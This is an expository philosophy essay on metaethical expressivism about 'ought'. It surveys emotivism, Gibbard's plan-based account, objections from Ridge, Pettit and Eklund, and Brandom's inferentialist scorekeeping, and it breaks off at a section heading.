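# Expressivism about "ought": can preferring, planning and endorsing explain normative language?

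## What does it mean to say that "ought" expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact?

Expressivism is a view about the meaning of normative words such as "ought", "wrong", "good" and "reason". Expressivists hold that "you made your promise in March" expresses a belief about how things are, while "you ought to keep your promise" expresses a practical state of mind, such as approval, an intention or a plan. Although the second sentence also seems to state a fact, they think "ought" gets its meaning from that state of mind and not from a fact it describes. The view belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral and other normative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It does not imply which of those claims to accept, so expressivists can still hold that people ought to keep their promises.

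Normative claims are claims about what people ought to do, feel or believe, or about what is a reason for what. Descriptive claims are about how things are. Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish them, because the same sentence can be used to make either kind of claim. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), noted that "x is wrong" can state merely that x offends the moral sense of a particular society. An anthropologist who writes that in a certain village it is wrong to whistle after dark is describing the village without objecting to whistling herself. Expressivists are concerned with the other use, in which the speaker takes a stand against whistling.

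Cognitivists hold that normative judgments are beliefs and that normative sentences are true or false in the way other sentences are. (They need not think that any moral sentence is true; error theorists are cognitivists who think they are all false.) Non-cognitivists deny both claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* separates the denial that moral sentences ascribe properties in any substantial sense from the denial that the state of mind behind them is a belief. Non-cognitivists hold that this state is instead a non-cognitive attitude, such as approval, preference or intention, which moves a person to change the world and does not represent it. The two denials alone don't explain what "wrong" means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, the early non-cognitivists explained how ethical claims do not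 get their meaning, and expressivists add that the meaning comes from the attitudes people express with them. Many philosophers still use "non-cognitivism" and "expressivism" for the same view.

### "Boo" and "I disapprove"

Expressivists hold that calling murder wrong expresses disapproval of it without reporting that disapproval. The most common misreading of expressivism confuses it with subjectivism, a cognitivist theory on which "wrong" means "I dislike it". For a subjectivist, "murder is wrong" describes the speaker's own mind, so it is true if the speaker disapproves of murder and false if not. Ayer used boredom to explain the difference between reporting and expressing. A man can report his boredom by saying "I am bored", or he can express it through his tone and gestures while he talks about something else. Booing a referee expresses disapproval in this second way, so a boo can be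 insincere but not false.

The difference matters because subjectivism faces problems that expressivists hope to avoid. *Expression for Expressivists* (Schroeder 2008) describes two. Suppose "murder is wrong" were true exactly when "I disapprove of murder" is. Then anyone could truly say "if I didn't disapprove of murder, it wouldn't be wrong", since anyone can truly say "if I didn't disapprove of murder, I wouldn't disapprove of murder". But nobody has that kind of control over right and wrong. Now suppose Sally says murder is wrong and Jim says it isn't. If both are honestly reporting their attitudes, Sally has to grant that what Jim said is true, but she should be able to call it false.

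Schroeder then points out that neither problem is specific to morality. If "grass is green" reported the speaker's belief, grass would not be green if the speaker didn't believe it was. But "grass is green" expresses a belief, while "I believe that grass is green" reports one, and the two sentences are true in different circumstances. Expressivists propose that "murder is wrong" is related to "I disapprove of murder" in the same way, which Schroeder calls the parity thesis. If it holds, whatever makes the colour of grass independent of our beliefs also makes the wrongness of murder independent of our disapproval.

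The claim that moral sentences express attitudes in the same way that ordinary sentences express beliefs is elegant, but it depends on what "express" means, and Schroeder argues that none of the senses everyone accepts can support it. The claim also has a testable consequence. "It's raining but I don't think it's raining" is not a contradiction, yet it sounds absurd, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should then sound absurd in the same way. Woods, in a 2015 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, objected that many sentences of this sort don't. Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner have since tested the murder sentence, in work that Bauer (2026) announced in *Moral Language and Moore's Paradox* under the subtitle "Challenging Moral Expressivism". Expressivists can reply that "disapprove" may be the wrong word.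 Schroeder himself uses it as a stand-in for whatever attitude the theory turns out to need, and English may have no word for that attitude, though this would make the theory harder to test.

### The open question argument

Part of the case for expressivism comes from an argument that G. E. Moore made famous for another purpose. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore wanted to show that nobody can define "good" in other terms. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then asking "is it good to desire to desire A?" would be asking whether the desire to desire A is one of the things we desire to desire. Nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind. The question is as easy to understand as "is A good?", and a person who knows exactly what the words mean can still doubt the answer, so the definition does not give the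 meaning of "good". The same test can be applied to any other definition. For example, "good" does not mean "pleasant", since someone who wonders whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant.

Moore saw three possibilities: "good" stands for something complex, which can be defined; it stands for something simple, which cannot; or it means nothing. He thought his test ruled out the first and third, and concluded that goodness is a simple property of its own kind. Non-cognitivists kept the test but added a fourth possibility, that "good" has a meaning but does not name a property. Charles Stevenson used this idea to explain the open question in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He held that to ask whether a thing is good is to ask for influence, and that a person can still sensibly ask for influence however many facts she knows about the thing. The same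 account would explain why purely descriptive premises never yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, a principle that philosophers trace to David Hume. On this account, the conclusion expresses an attitude that the premises do not.

The best-known reply is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same property. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, but chemists discovered that they refer to the same substance. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even if nobody could discover this by thinking about the word. This reply is a bigger problem for Moore than for the expressivist, who needs only the claim that the meanings differ. But that claim is also open to doubt. A competent speaker can doubt almost any definition, even a correct one, so the fact that a question feels open proves little.

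### The argument from motivation

The other argument starts from the effect of moral judgment on what people do. Michael Smith, in the opening paper of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), set the problem out as three claims, each of them plausible alone:

1. Moral judgments express beliefs.
2. Anyone who judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it, though other motives may outweigh it.
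3. Motivation always involves a desire.

Together these claims entail that having a certain belief guarantees having a certain desire. Yet belief and desire seem to be separate states, since a person's beliefs about the world don't seem to settle what she wants to do about it. So at least one of the claims must be false, unless the conflict is only apparent, as Smith hoped to show. Non-cognitivists reject the claim that the judgment is a belief. If the judgment is instead a desire-like state, its connection to wanting needs no further explanation.

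Philosophers usually explain the difference between belief and desire by "direction of fit". Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it is mistaken if it doesn't match the world. A desire is like the shopping list, and expressivists think "I ought to keep my promise" expresses an attitude that is like the list too.

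The metaphor is hard to define. Smith tried to define it using dispositions, or tendencies to act or respond in certain ways, described without normative words. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp object that a driver on a hot, dry road can see what look like puddles ahead and never stop believing that the road is dry. The appearance would remove the belief only if the driver took it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is already a belief, so the definition is circular. Anscombe's version avoids tendencies but relies on the word "mistake", which is normative.

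Critics of the motivation argument mostly attack the second claim. Their standard example is the amoralist, who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong and does not care. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who turned emotivism into a theory of prescriptions, replied that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Philippa Foot compared morality with etiquette. Someone can know that he should answer a letter written in the third person in the third person, yet feel no pull to do it, and she asked why the moral "should" should be any different. Smith took from Foot's challenge a distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it. He weakened the second claim to say that anyone who makes the judgment is either motivated or irrational. This does not obviously help expressivists, because if the judgment is the attitude, even irrational people who make the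 judgment must have the attitude.

Hare had better evidence for a looser link. He argued that the main reason to translate a foreign word as "good" is that its speakers generally use it to guide their choices. This supports a connection that holds for most people most of the time, which leaves room for the occasional amoralist. But a cognitivist can accept that connection too, so it gives us reason to think that moral words have a practical function, but not that moral judgments aren't beliefs.

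### From exclamation marks to plans

Another motive for expressivism was that, as Núñez puts it in *Expressivism, Moral Psychology and Direction of Fit*, expressivists don't have to explain what normative facts are or how we could know them. This mattered most to Ayer, a logical positivist. He held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or experience could verify it, and that moral sentences meet neither condition. He concluded that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing. The speaker might as well have written "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks of a special shape to show moral disapproval. Ayer accepted that two people who differ over stealing do not strictly contradict each other, and that what passes for argument about values is argument about facts or, when there are no more facts to argue about, abuse.

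Stevenson thought that people do disagree about values, much as two friends disagree when one wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. Neither need have a false belief, but neither is content to leave the other's wish as it is. They can give reasons (Garbo is at the Bijou, Toscanini is conducting), and the reasons work by changing what the other person wants. Moral judgments do the same with approval. Stevenson compared the difference between older theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. When people agree on all the facts and still disagree morally, he saw no rational method of ending the dispute, only persuasion. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), tried to give reasoning a larger role. He took moral judgments to be prescriptions, closely related to commands but universal, so that anyone who calls an act wrong must call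 every relevantly similar act wrong, including her own. This also explained, without a theory of moral properties, why two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. A speaker who judges exact duplicates differently is inconsistent.

Present-day expressivists have developed emotivism rather than repudiated it, as van Roojen (2015) observes in *Expressivism*. Much of this work concerns sentences more complicated than "stealing is wrong", especially those that contain a moral claim without asserting it, as when "stealing is wrong" follows "if". Simon Blackburn used the name "quasi-realism" for the project of justifying talk of moral truth, knowledge and error from an expressivist starting point. Allan Gibbard replaced emotions and commands first with the acceptance of norms and later with plans. Robert Brandom shifted the focus from the state of mind behind "ought"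 to the word's role in reasoning.

### What a sentence means, and why it means that

A dictionary defines the German word "Schnee" as snow. The word has that meaning because of the habits of German speakers, but it doesn't mean anything about those habits. Philosophers call a theory that assigns meanings to sentences a semantic theory, and a theory of what gives sentences those meanings a metasemantic theory.

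Expressivists can put attitudes in either the semantics or the metasemantics of "ought". If they put them in the semantics, the meaning of "you ought to keep your promise" is the attitude it expresses, and they must explain how the attitudes behind short sentences combine into the attitudes behind long ones. If they put them in the metasemantics, the sentence simply means that you ought to keep your promise, ordinary semantics can handle how long sentences are built, and the attitude only helps explain how "ought" acquired its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the hope that this second approach will solve the problem about "if", along with some scepticism about whether it helps. It also raises the question of how such a view would still differ from cognitivism, since cognitivists can also let attitudes help settle what a word means.

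The difference, if there is one, must lie in the order of explanation. According to Chrisman's *Expressivism, Inferentialism and the Theory of Meaning*, metasemantic expressivists have to reject the view that ethical claims ultimately mean what they do because of how they describe the world. Semantic expressivists have more to defend. Schroeder argues that the parity thesis commits them to a view about all language, on which even "grass is green" inherits its content from the belief it expresses. What began as a modest proposal about moral words then depends on a controversial theory of meaning in general.

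### Three things "fully explained" can mean

These philosophers, from Stevenson to Brandom, want to explain talk of what we ought to do by describing what people use it to do. Whether they could explain it fully depends on which words the explanation is allowed to use.

On the strictest reading, an expressivist explanation of "ought" may appeal only to dispositions. In this spirit, Stevenson defined a word's meaning as its causal tendency to accompany certain psychological responses in everyone who speaks the language, and its emotive meaning as a tendency to produce or result from feelings. Smith's definition of belief and desire has the same form. An account of this kind would describe what people say, feel and do, and what they would do in other circumstances, but never what it would be correct for them to do. If it succeeded, a scientist with no normative vocabulary could fully explain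 why "ought" means what it does.

A more generous reading allows attitudes that carry their own demands of consistency. A man can want to spend noon in Paris and also want to spend it in London without being at fault. But if he intends both, and knows he can't do both, something has gone wrong, and we can say so without appealing to any fact about where he ought to be. Even Ayer thought that a man who condemns all acts of a certain type must, to be consistent, condemn a particular act once he sees that it belongs to the type. Hare's universal prescriptions and Gibbard's plans rely far more heavily on such demands. The explanation then contains no normative facts for "ought" to describe, but it does call some attitudes inconsistent, and a critic may ask whether "inconsistent" is itself a normative word.

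On the third reading, the explanation may itself use normative words. A complete description of how pieces of wood move across a board leaves out the rule that a bishop may move only diagonally, and without rules of that kind there is no chess. Brandom thinks that giving and asking for reasons also depends on rules, and that nobody can describe it as reasoning without saying what the participants may and must do. "Fully explained" then means only that the explanation needs no normative facts from outside the practice. The obvious objection is that this explains "ought" by using "ought". Defenders can answer that the word was what needed explaining, and that people could hold one another to their promises before any of them had a word for it.

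## Which practical state does "I ought" express: a feeling, a preference or a plan?

The simplest answer is a preference. Rudolf Carnap and Bertrand Russell suggested in 1935 that normative statements express wishes, so that "I ought to pack" would express a wish to pack. But *Modeling with Hyperplans* (Yalcin 2022) points out that Holmes can think he ought to pack and still prefer not to. Ought-judgments also conflict in a way that preferences don't. A woman who prefers tea to coffee doesn't think coffee drinkers are making a mistake, and if she expects to prefer coffee next year, she needn't think she will be mistaken then. But if she thinks she ought to repay a debt, she thinks anyone who denies it is mistaken, including herself if she later changes her mind.

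An addict may want a drug more than he wants anything else and still think he ought not to take it. We could say that he prefers, all things considered, to go without it, but then we need to explain why his craving, which is a preference like any other, doesn't count towards what he prefers all things considered.

Feelings have the same problem. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, describes someone who feels a flash of resentment when another person takes a piece of cake he had hoped for. He reasons that she had as much right to it as he did, so he has no cause for resentment. The feeling may then fade. If it doesn't, he resents her and also judges the resentment unwarranted, so the judgment must be something other than the feeling.

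### Standing by a desire

In a 1989 symposium with Smith and Johnston, David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drug but wants to be rid of that desire doesn't value the drug. Lewis was not an expressivist. He thought that whether something is a value depends on what we would value if we imagined it as fully as possible. An expressivist can accept his account of valuing without this further claim. Moore's question about whether it is good to desire to desire A is then no objection, because the expressivist is describing the state of mind of someone who calls a thing good, not defining "good".

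But a desire about a desire is still just a desire, and people have such desires for all sorts of reasons. A schoolboy who loves chess may wish he didn't, because the other boys laugh at him, without thinking any less of chess.

Simon Blackburn gives a richer account in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He describes a staircase of attitudes that starts with mere liking, rises to hostility towards people who act otherwise, and ends with the demand that everyone share that hostility. For Blackburn, to value something is to have a fairly stable concern for it and to be set against losing that concern. This distinguishes valuing honesty from liking tea. A person who values honesty would be dismayed to learn that a pill was about to make her stop caring about it, while few tea drinkers would mind a pill that made them like coffee.

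Blackburn has also tried to explain what we do when we doubt our own reactions. He suggests that to think an attitude fitting is to identify with it, which involves feeling able to stand by it or defend it, and at least feeling no shame or guilt about it. In his 2022 reply, Gibbard objects that people need not be ashamed of feelings they think unwarranted, and that they can defend a feeling as generous or engaging without defending it as warranted. If "standing by" a feeling means defending it as warranted, then Blackburn has used the notion he set out to explain. But Gibbard concedes that if there is no special state of mind behind normative judgment, a loose cluster of reactions like the one Blackburn describes may be the best explanation anyone can give.

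### Accepting a norm

Gibbard first took that special state to be norm acceptance. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) he held that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. He distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people followed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Gibbard thought they accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. The addict is similarly moved by something other than the norms he accepts.

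Gibbard explains norm acceptance by its function in a species that talks. People discuss what to do and how to feel about situations that aren't in front of them, and their conclusions help control their emotions later. Someone who can be talked out of resentment over a piece of cake avoids a damaging quarrel, so natural selection may have favoured this capacity. Gibbard calls this speculation, and in 2022 he added that states of norm acceptance aren't part of standard psychology and that the reasonable bet may be that they don't exist.

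Another worry is that the account would be circular if accepting a norm meant thinking that one ought to follow it. Gibbard's later theory relies on planning instead, and nobody doubts that people make plans.

### What a plan does

Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are distinct mental states that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. We have them partly because we can't reconsider everything at every moment. Suppose a woman plans to visit her brother in Lisbon in May. She stops considering trips to Oslo for the same week, starts looking for a flight, and doesn't reopen the question each morning, as she might if she merely felt like going. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes norms that require plans to be consistent, include means to their ends, and have some stability over time. A preference for Lisbon need not meet any of these demands.

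In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard proposed that thinking what I ought to do is thinking what to do. To judge that I ought to pack is to have decided to pack. He can then explain Moore's open question much as Stevenson did, except that for Gibbard a decision remains open once the facts are known.

But most ought-judgments are about other people, and nobody can carry out another person's plans. Gibbard's answer is that we plan for being in their position. When Holmes thinks that Mrs Hudson ought to stay indoors, he is planning what to do if he is in her exact situation. Ridge (2018), in *Expressivism and Collectives*, uses chess to show why Gibbard needs such an elaborate account. I can think that my opponent ought to move her knight without wanting her to move it or being at all inclined to point the move out. So my judgment isn't a preference that she move it or an intention to get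 her to do so. Gibbard's own example is Brutus, who plots to bring Caesar to the Senate but can still think that, if he were Caesar, he would stay at home.

Gibbard thinks we can plan for being Caesar, even though he agrees that no way the world might have gone would have made him Caesar. In his view, we can plan for anything we can't rule out with complete certainty. For example, he might turn out not to be the son of the man who raised him. If he is that man's son, he could not have been anyone else's, but he can still decide which man to honour if he turns out not to be. Being Caesar is a much more remote possibility of the same kind.

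Ayars thinks this is needlessly complicated. On her "Simple View", the judgment that Mary ought to leave is a decision for Mary that she leave, and the person making it doesn't have to imagine being Mary. This is closer to how giving advice feels, but it makes the chess case harder. Ayars accepts that the standard form of rational egoism, on which each person ought to pursue her own interests, is incoherent on her account. Egoism may well be false, but it seems odd for a theory of what "ought" means to imply that egoism is incoherent.

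An example of Yalcin's also seems to count against the Simple View. John's puppy and Niko's kitten have both swallowed poison, and there is only enough antidote for one. Jay thinks that John ought to steal it for the puppy and that Niko ought to steal it for the kitten. His view is coherent, but if he were deciding for both of them, he would be choosing two thefts that can't both succeed. Gibbard can say that Jay has one plan for being John and another for being Niko. Yalcin's own objection concerns whose information the plan should use. We often think about what someone ought to do given the facts as we know them, and we don't always take on her ignorance when we imagine being in her place.

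### Inconsistent plans and disagreement

A man who plans to be in both Paris and London at noon must fail to carry out one of his plans. This explains what is wrong with ordinary inconsistent plans, but not with inconsistent plans for what to do if I were Caesar, since I will never carry out any of those. Gibbard answers that inconsistent plans can't all belong to one complete plan for living, which would cover every situation a person could face.

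Gibbard illustrates the demands this makes with a puzzle from Richard Zeckhauser. Someone has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Would she pay more to remove the only bullet, or to remove one bullet of four? Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet, but Gibbard thinks they should pay more to remove one of four. With four bullets, her chance of survival is one in three. It would also be one in three if she had to play once with three bullets and then, if she survived, again with two. Removing one of the four bullets raises her chance to one in two, and so does removing both bullets before the second round. So removing one bullet of four should be worth as much to her as removing both bullets from a gun that holds two, and that is surely worth more than removing the only bullet from a gun that holds one. Gibbard grants that decision theorists still dispute this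 kind of argument. But the puzzle shows how plans can conflict in ways the planner doesn't notice, even when she will never face the choice.

Philosophers also disagree about why plans should be consistent. Bratman (2016) lists several explanations, including that the norms are useful as a general policy, that they derive from the norms for belief, and that they are a myth. His own account stresses the practical reasons for being a planner. Those reasons clearly apply to planning a trip to Lisbon, but it is much harder to see how they apply to planning what to do in Caesar's place on the Ides of March. Perhaps thinking through Caesar's choice is practice for our own choices, and would be of little use if we allowed contradictions in it. But Gibbard's planning is much more ambitious than the activity Bratman describes, and evidence that people do one isn't evidence that they do the other.

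Gibbard uses these demands of consistency to explain disagreement. Suppose you plan to go to the Senate if you are Caesar, and I plan to stay at home in that case. I can't adopt your plan without giving up mine. That alone is not enough for disagreement, since I also can't adopt your preference for coffee without giving up my preference for tea, and we needn't disagree about anything there. Gibbard must also show that we treat each other's plans as answers to a shared question. He has a good case for a single person. Nobody can plan over time while rethinking everything from scratch, so a planner has to treat her earlier conclusions as things to accept or reject. Gibbard thinks we treat other people's conclusions in much the same way when we think together about how to live. But if someone had no interest in thinking with others, her plans would differ from theirs, and it is less clear that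 she would disagree with them.

If planning explains why moral disagreement is so deep, it might seem to predict too much disagreement elsewhere. Mark Schroeder raises this problem in *Convergence in Plan* (2022). Gibbard thinks claims about what words mean are normative too, yet people mostly agree about them. Schroeder replies that people's plans can converge for many reasons. The meanings of the words may commit every rational person to some conclusions. Other conclusions, such as the wrongness of torturing people for fun, may be widely shared because evolution favoured cooperation.

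### Planning without judging, and judging without planning

In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to choose either. But a shopper can decide to take one of two identical tins without thinking that she ought to take that one, so deciding can't be the same as judging that one ought.

Gibbard answers by splitting the decision into two stages. The shopper first forms her preferences among the options, and then, if several are tied at the top, she just picks one. Only the first stage is normative thinking. Another objection is that she also believes either tin would be okay, and this belief isn't a plan to take either. If "okay" needs an explanation that doesn't mention plans, "ought" may need one too, since we can define what a person ought to do as what it is okay to do and not okay not to do. Gibbard replies that to believe an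 option okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. Normative judgments then consist of preferences and restrictions on preferences. This brings the theory back towards preference, but adds a restriction that the tea drinker lacks, since she prefers tea without ruling out a preference for coffee.

Weakness of will is the opposite case. A man concludes in the morning that he ought to stop drinking, and that evening, still thinking so, he pours himself a whisky. This is no problem for Gibbard's view if the man had a plan and failed to carry it out. Gibbard's example is an alcoholic who plans not to drink on Saturday, although he expects to give in to the craving. As Ridge notes, such a person will normally believe that he intends not to drink, and we would expect him to take precautions, such as keeping away from temptation. Both the belief and the precautions are signs that he really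 has a plan.

The harder case is someone who thinks she ought to give to charity but never forms an intention to do so. Gibbard can reply, much as Hare did about the amoralist, that she isn't using "ought" in the sense he is explaining, which is the "ought" that concludes deliberation after everything else has been considered. English "ought" is also weaker than "must". Silk (2022), in *Weak and strong necessity modals*, argues that "you must help" says that helping is necessary as things actually are, while "you ought to help" leaves open whether it is necessary. But if Gibbard's reply applies to everyone who fails to plan, no example could count against his theory.

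The two-stage version can accommodate the woman more easily, since she might prefer giving to not giving without ever deciding to give. But then we need to know which of her preferences count, because in another sense she plainly prefers to keep the money. The same question arose about the addict. Brandom avoids the problem by holding that a person can acknowledge a practical commitment and fail to act on it.

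### What groups ought to do

People say that Microsoft ought to fix its software, or that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq. If Gibbard is right, the second judgment is a plan for what to do in the position of the United States, which includes being a country. Ridge argues that nobody has plans like this.

Ridge's argument relies on functionalism about the mind, the view that a mental state is an intention because of its typical causes and effects. People who intend to do something usually believe that they intend it, and would try to do it if they thought the time had come. Suppose a woman thinks that the United States should have gone to war with Germany in 1940. If we asked whether she plans to go to war should she turn out to be the United States, she would think we were joking. She could only come to believe that she was the United States by going mad, and we can't predict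 what she would do then. Ridge thinks that planning to be Superman is different. I can imagine waking up to find that my life so far was a dream and that I am Superman, but I can't imagine waking up as the United States, because there is nothing it is like to be a country.

Gibbard might reply that claims about groups are really about their members. Ridge's counterexample is a man who thinks that the United States should pass a petrol tax but that his own senator, who promised to oppose new taxes, should vote against it. An egoist could even think that the country ought to pass the tax and that every politician ought to vote no. Another possible reply is that we only pretend to be the group and plan within the pretence. But a father who plays Darth Vader in a game with his son may plan to destroy a planet without judging that anyone ought to.

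Ridge's own solution combines plan and belief. A person's plans rule out certain standards for deciding what to do, and she commits herself to acting only in ways that the remaining standards allow. Her judgment about the United States is then partly a belief that every remaining standard would require the country to pass the tax, so she does not have to plan what to do as a country. Ridge admits that reasons only groups could have, such as a reason to carry out the general will of their members, remain a difficulty. It is hard to see why a person's plans for her own conduct would favour one standard over another on matters that concern only groups.

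I think Ridge's objection succeeds against Gibbard's theory as it stands. People can plan on behalf of a group they belong to, as a board does for its company, but this doesn't explain the judgment of an outsider who thinks the company ought to pay its taxes. The hybrid view fixes the problem, with the fairly minor drawback that an ought-judgment is no longer purely a practical state.

### Are these plans already beliefs?

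In a 2006 critical notice of *Thinking How to Live*, Philip Pettit argued that Gibbard's planners already hold beliefs about what to do. They weigh considerations, ask whether they have reached the right conclusion, and revise it when it conflicts with their other conclusions. It seems natural to describe such a person as believing that one of her options is the thing to do, not just as being inclined towards it. If she needs that belief to plan, planning can't explain what the belief is.

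Gibbard can accept that planners have such beliefs, and say that having the belief consists in having the plan. The dispute is then about whether the plan explains the belief or the belief explains the plan. Gibbard argues that anyone who starts with the belief has to say what "ought" means in it, and that starting with the plan is better if the alternative involves strange non-natural properties. Pettit's side can answer that this is a reason to hope Gibbard's explanation works, but not evidence that it does.

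We can use Bratman's description of planning to test the view that "I ought" expresses a plan. A child who decides to build a tower and goes to look for blocks has a plan in his sense, and we don't need to credit her with any thoughts about what she ought to do. But a plan like hers could also result from mere picking. To separate judging from picking, Gibbard adds that the planner rules out certain preferences. It is hard to say what ruling out a preference involves without saying that the planner judges it mistaken, and Pettit's objection seems strongest to me here.

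### Which attitude is moral?

Someone can think she ought to sharpen her pencil without thinking it immoral to leave it blunt. So even if every ought-judgment is a plan, expressivists have to explain what makes some of these judgments moral. Roughly, Gibbard holds that to think an act wrong is to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in other people. Judgments about what is warranted are like plans for what to feel. Gibbard admits that this sounds artificial, because nobody can choose to feel guilty. But feelings respond to such judgments to some extent. Resentment over the cake, for example, may fade once the person who feels it sees that it is unwarranted.

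He has since changed the details of his account. At Howard Nye's suggestion, he added a guilt-tinged aversion felt before the act, and by 2022 he had accepted Nye's view that questions of right and wrong are questions of how to feel obligated to act. Groups are a problem here too, since it isn't clear that a country can feel guilty. Ridge suggests that thinking either guilt or resentment warranted should be enough, and people do resent countries.

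Gibbard's account risks circularity, because if guilt is the feeling that one has done wrong, we can't use it to explain what "wrong" means. He therefore needs to identify guilt and resentment by their causes and by how they make people act. Resentment, for example, leads people to punish. This seems possible for resentment, which is close to anger. It is harder for guilt, because without the thought of having done wrong, guilt is difficult to tell apart from shame or from fear of other people's anger.

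### "Ought" and "ought*"

Suppose another community has a word that they use as we use "ought", to conclude deliberation, guide action and criticise each other, but the word applies to different acts. Matti Eklund writes the rival concept as "ought\*". It might be true both that you ought to keep your promise and that you ought\* to break it. You can truly say that you ought to do what you ought to do, but they can just as truly say that you ought\* to do what you ought\* to do. Even if each community knows every truth about what its own concept applies to, the two will still act differently.

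Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, directs this puzzle at what he calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some acts over others. A more modest realist can accept that there are facts about both what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do, without claiming that either concept is privileged. The ardent realist wants to say that ours is. If "privileged" is normative, it has a rival too, and ought\* is privileged\*. If it is descriptive, it is unclear why being privileged should matter to someone deciding what to do. The realist might instead deny that two words with the same practical role could ever apply to different acts. But then we can imagine a community whose normative words have a somewhat different role from ours, and a similar question comes up about which system of concepts to use.

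Expressivists seem to have a quick answer. If "ought" is whatever word people use to express their plans, we should translate the other community's word as "ought", and they simply disagree with us about what to do. Eklund accepts that everyone who deliberates may need a concept like Gibbard's "ought" to conclude deliberation, but he denies that all such concepts must therefore apply to the same acts. An expressivist could add that calling a sentence true just expresses the same attitude as the sentence itself. A speaker who approves of keeping promises would then call both "you ought to" and "you ought\* to" true of it, and for her the two words would always apply to the same acts. Eklund replies that this only shows that she expresses the same attitude with both words, and does not explain in what sense reality supports her view.

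Camil Golub defended the expressivist answer in 2022. Golub argued that if the other community's concepts are very different from ours, we can ignore them because they don't compete with ours. If they are similar enough to compete, whose claims are true is an ordinary normative question, and we can argue for our answer as we would in any other moral dispute. Eklund asks why the argument should come out in our favour. If the reason is how the world is, or something about the practical role of "ought", a realist can give the same reason. He concludes that any solution expressivism offers to the puzzle is already available to other views.

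Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, is more favourable to non-cognitivists because he asks how we decide what to do once we know what we ought to do. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that by a rival standard we ought not to. We still have to decide whether to kill the one. Clarke-Doane argues that no further fact can settle this, since any fact that seemed to settle it would also have a rival. An intention does settle it, because it ends deliberation and we can't do both. So he thinks only non-cognitivists who identify "what ought I to do?" with "what to do?", and treat deciding as basic, avoid the problem.

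Eklund discusses a similar view as a separate option. On this view, "ought" describes facts, and only the question of what to do calls for an expressivist account. This would give up expressivism about most normative language but keep Gibbard's idea that deciding is not finding out a fact. Eklund also considers whether there could be a rival question, what to do\*, which would raise the puzzle again. I think Clarke-Doane has the stronger position here, because a person can keep asking questions with new words but can't both kill the one and spare him.

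We can therefore identify a community's word for "ought" by its tie to planning, but this tie doesn't determine which community's plans to share. An expressivist who follows Gibbard should say that which plans to share is another question about what to do.

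## How could "ought" make explicit what practical reasoning already contains?

Gibbard looks for the meaning of "ought" in the mind of someone deciding what to do. Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, looks for it in conversation, where people give reasons for what they do and ask others for theirs. He thinks people could already do this, treating some reasons as good and others as bad, before they had any word for "ought", and that the word let them say which were which. The account, from Brandom's *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (1998), belongs to a general theory called inferentialism, on which a word's meaning is its role in reasoning.

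### Keeping score

Suppose Nora tells a colleague that the 8.15 train isn't running. She has committed herself to more than that one sentence. She can't now say that she will meet her brother off the 8.15, and if her colleague misses an appointment because he relied on her, he can blame her. He can also ask how she knows. If she never looked at the board and nobody told her, she wasn't entitled to the claim, even though she had committed herself to it.

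Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping. Each person tracks what everyone is committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to, and a remark's significance is how it changes this score. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, adds that to understand a remark is to know what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out. A parrot that squawks "not running" commits itself to nothing, because nobody can ask it for reasons.

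Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. One difference is that people who are obliged to do something are normally also permitted to do it, whereas Nora was committed to a claim she wasn't entitled to make.

Intentions are commitments too. When Nora decides to take the bus instead, she takes on what Brandom calls a practical commitment, a commitment to act. She can't also plan to share a taxi, she has to find the bus stop, and anyone can ask her why she is going by bus. But she hasn't promised anyone that she will take the bus, and she can change her mind without penalty, just as she can about the train. Much of this matches Bratman's description of plans, but Bratman was describing a state of mind, while Brandom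 is describing a person's standing with other people.

Brandom thinks an explanation of practical reasoning has to start with reasoning about what is the case. Someone who intends to put a ball through a hoop must know what would count as the ball going through the hoop, so she must already be able to make and understand claims. He also compares acting with perceiving. Someone who sees a red car and says so goes from the world to a commitment, while someone who decides to raise her arm and then raises it goes from a commitment to the world. Both abilities depend on reliable dispositions, and Brandom hopes this makes the will seem no more mysterious than the ability to notice red things.

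### What "if" lets us say

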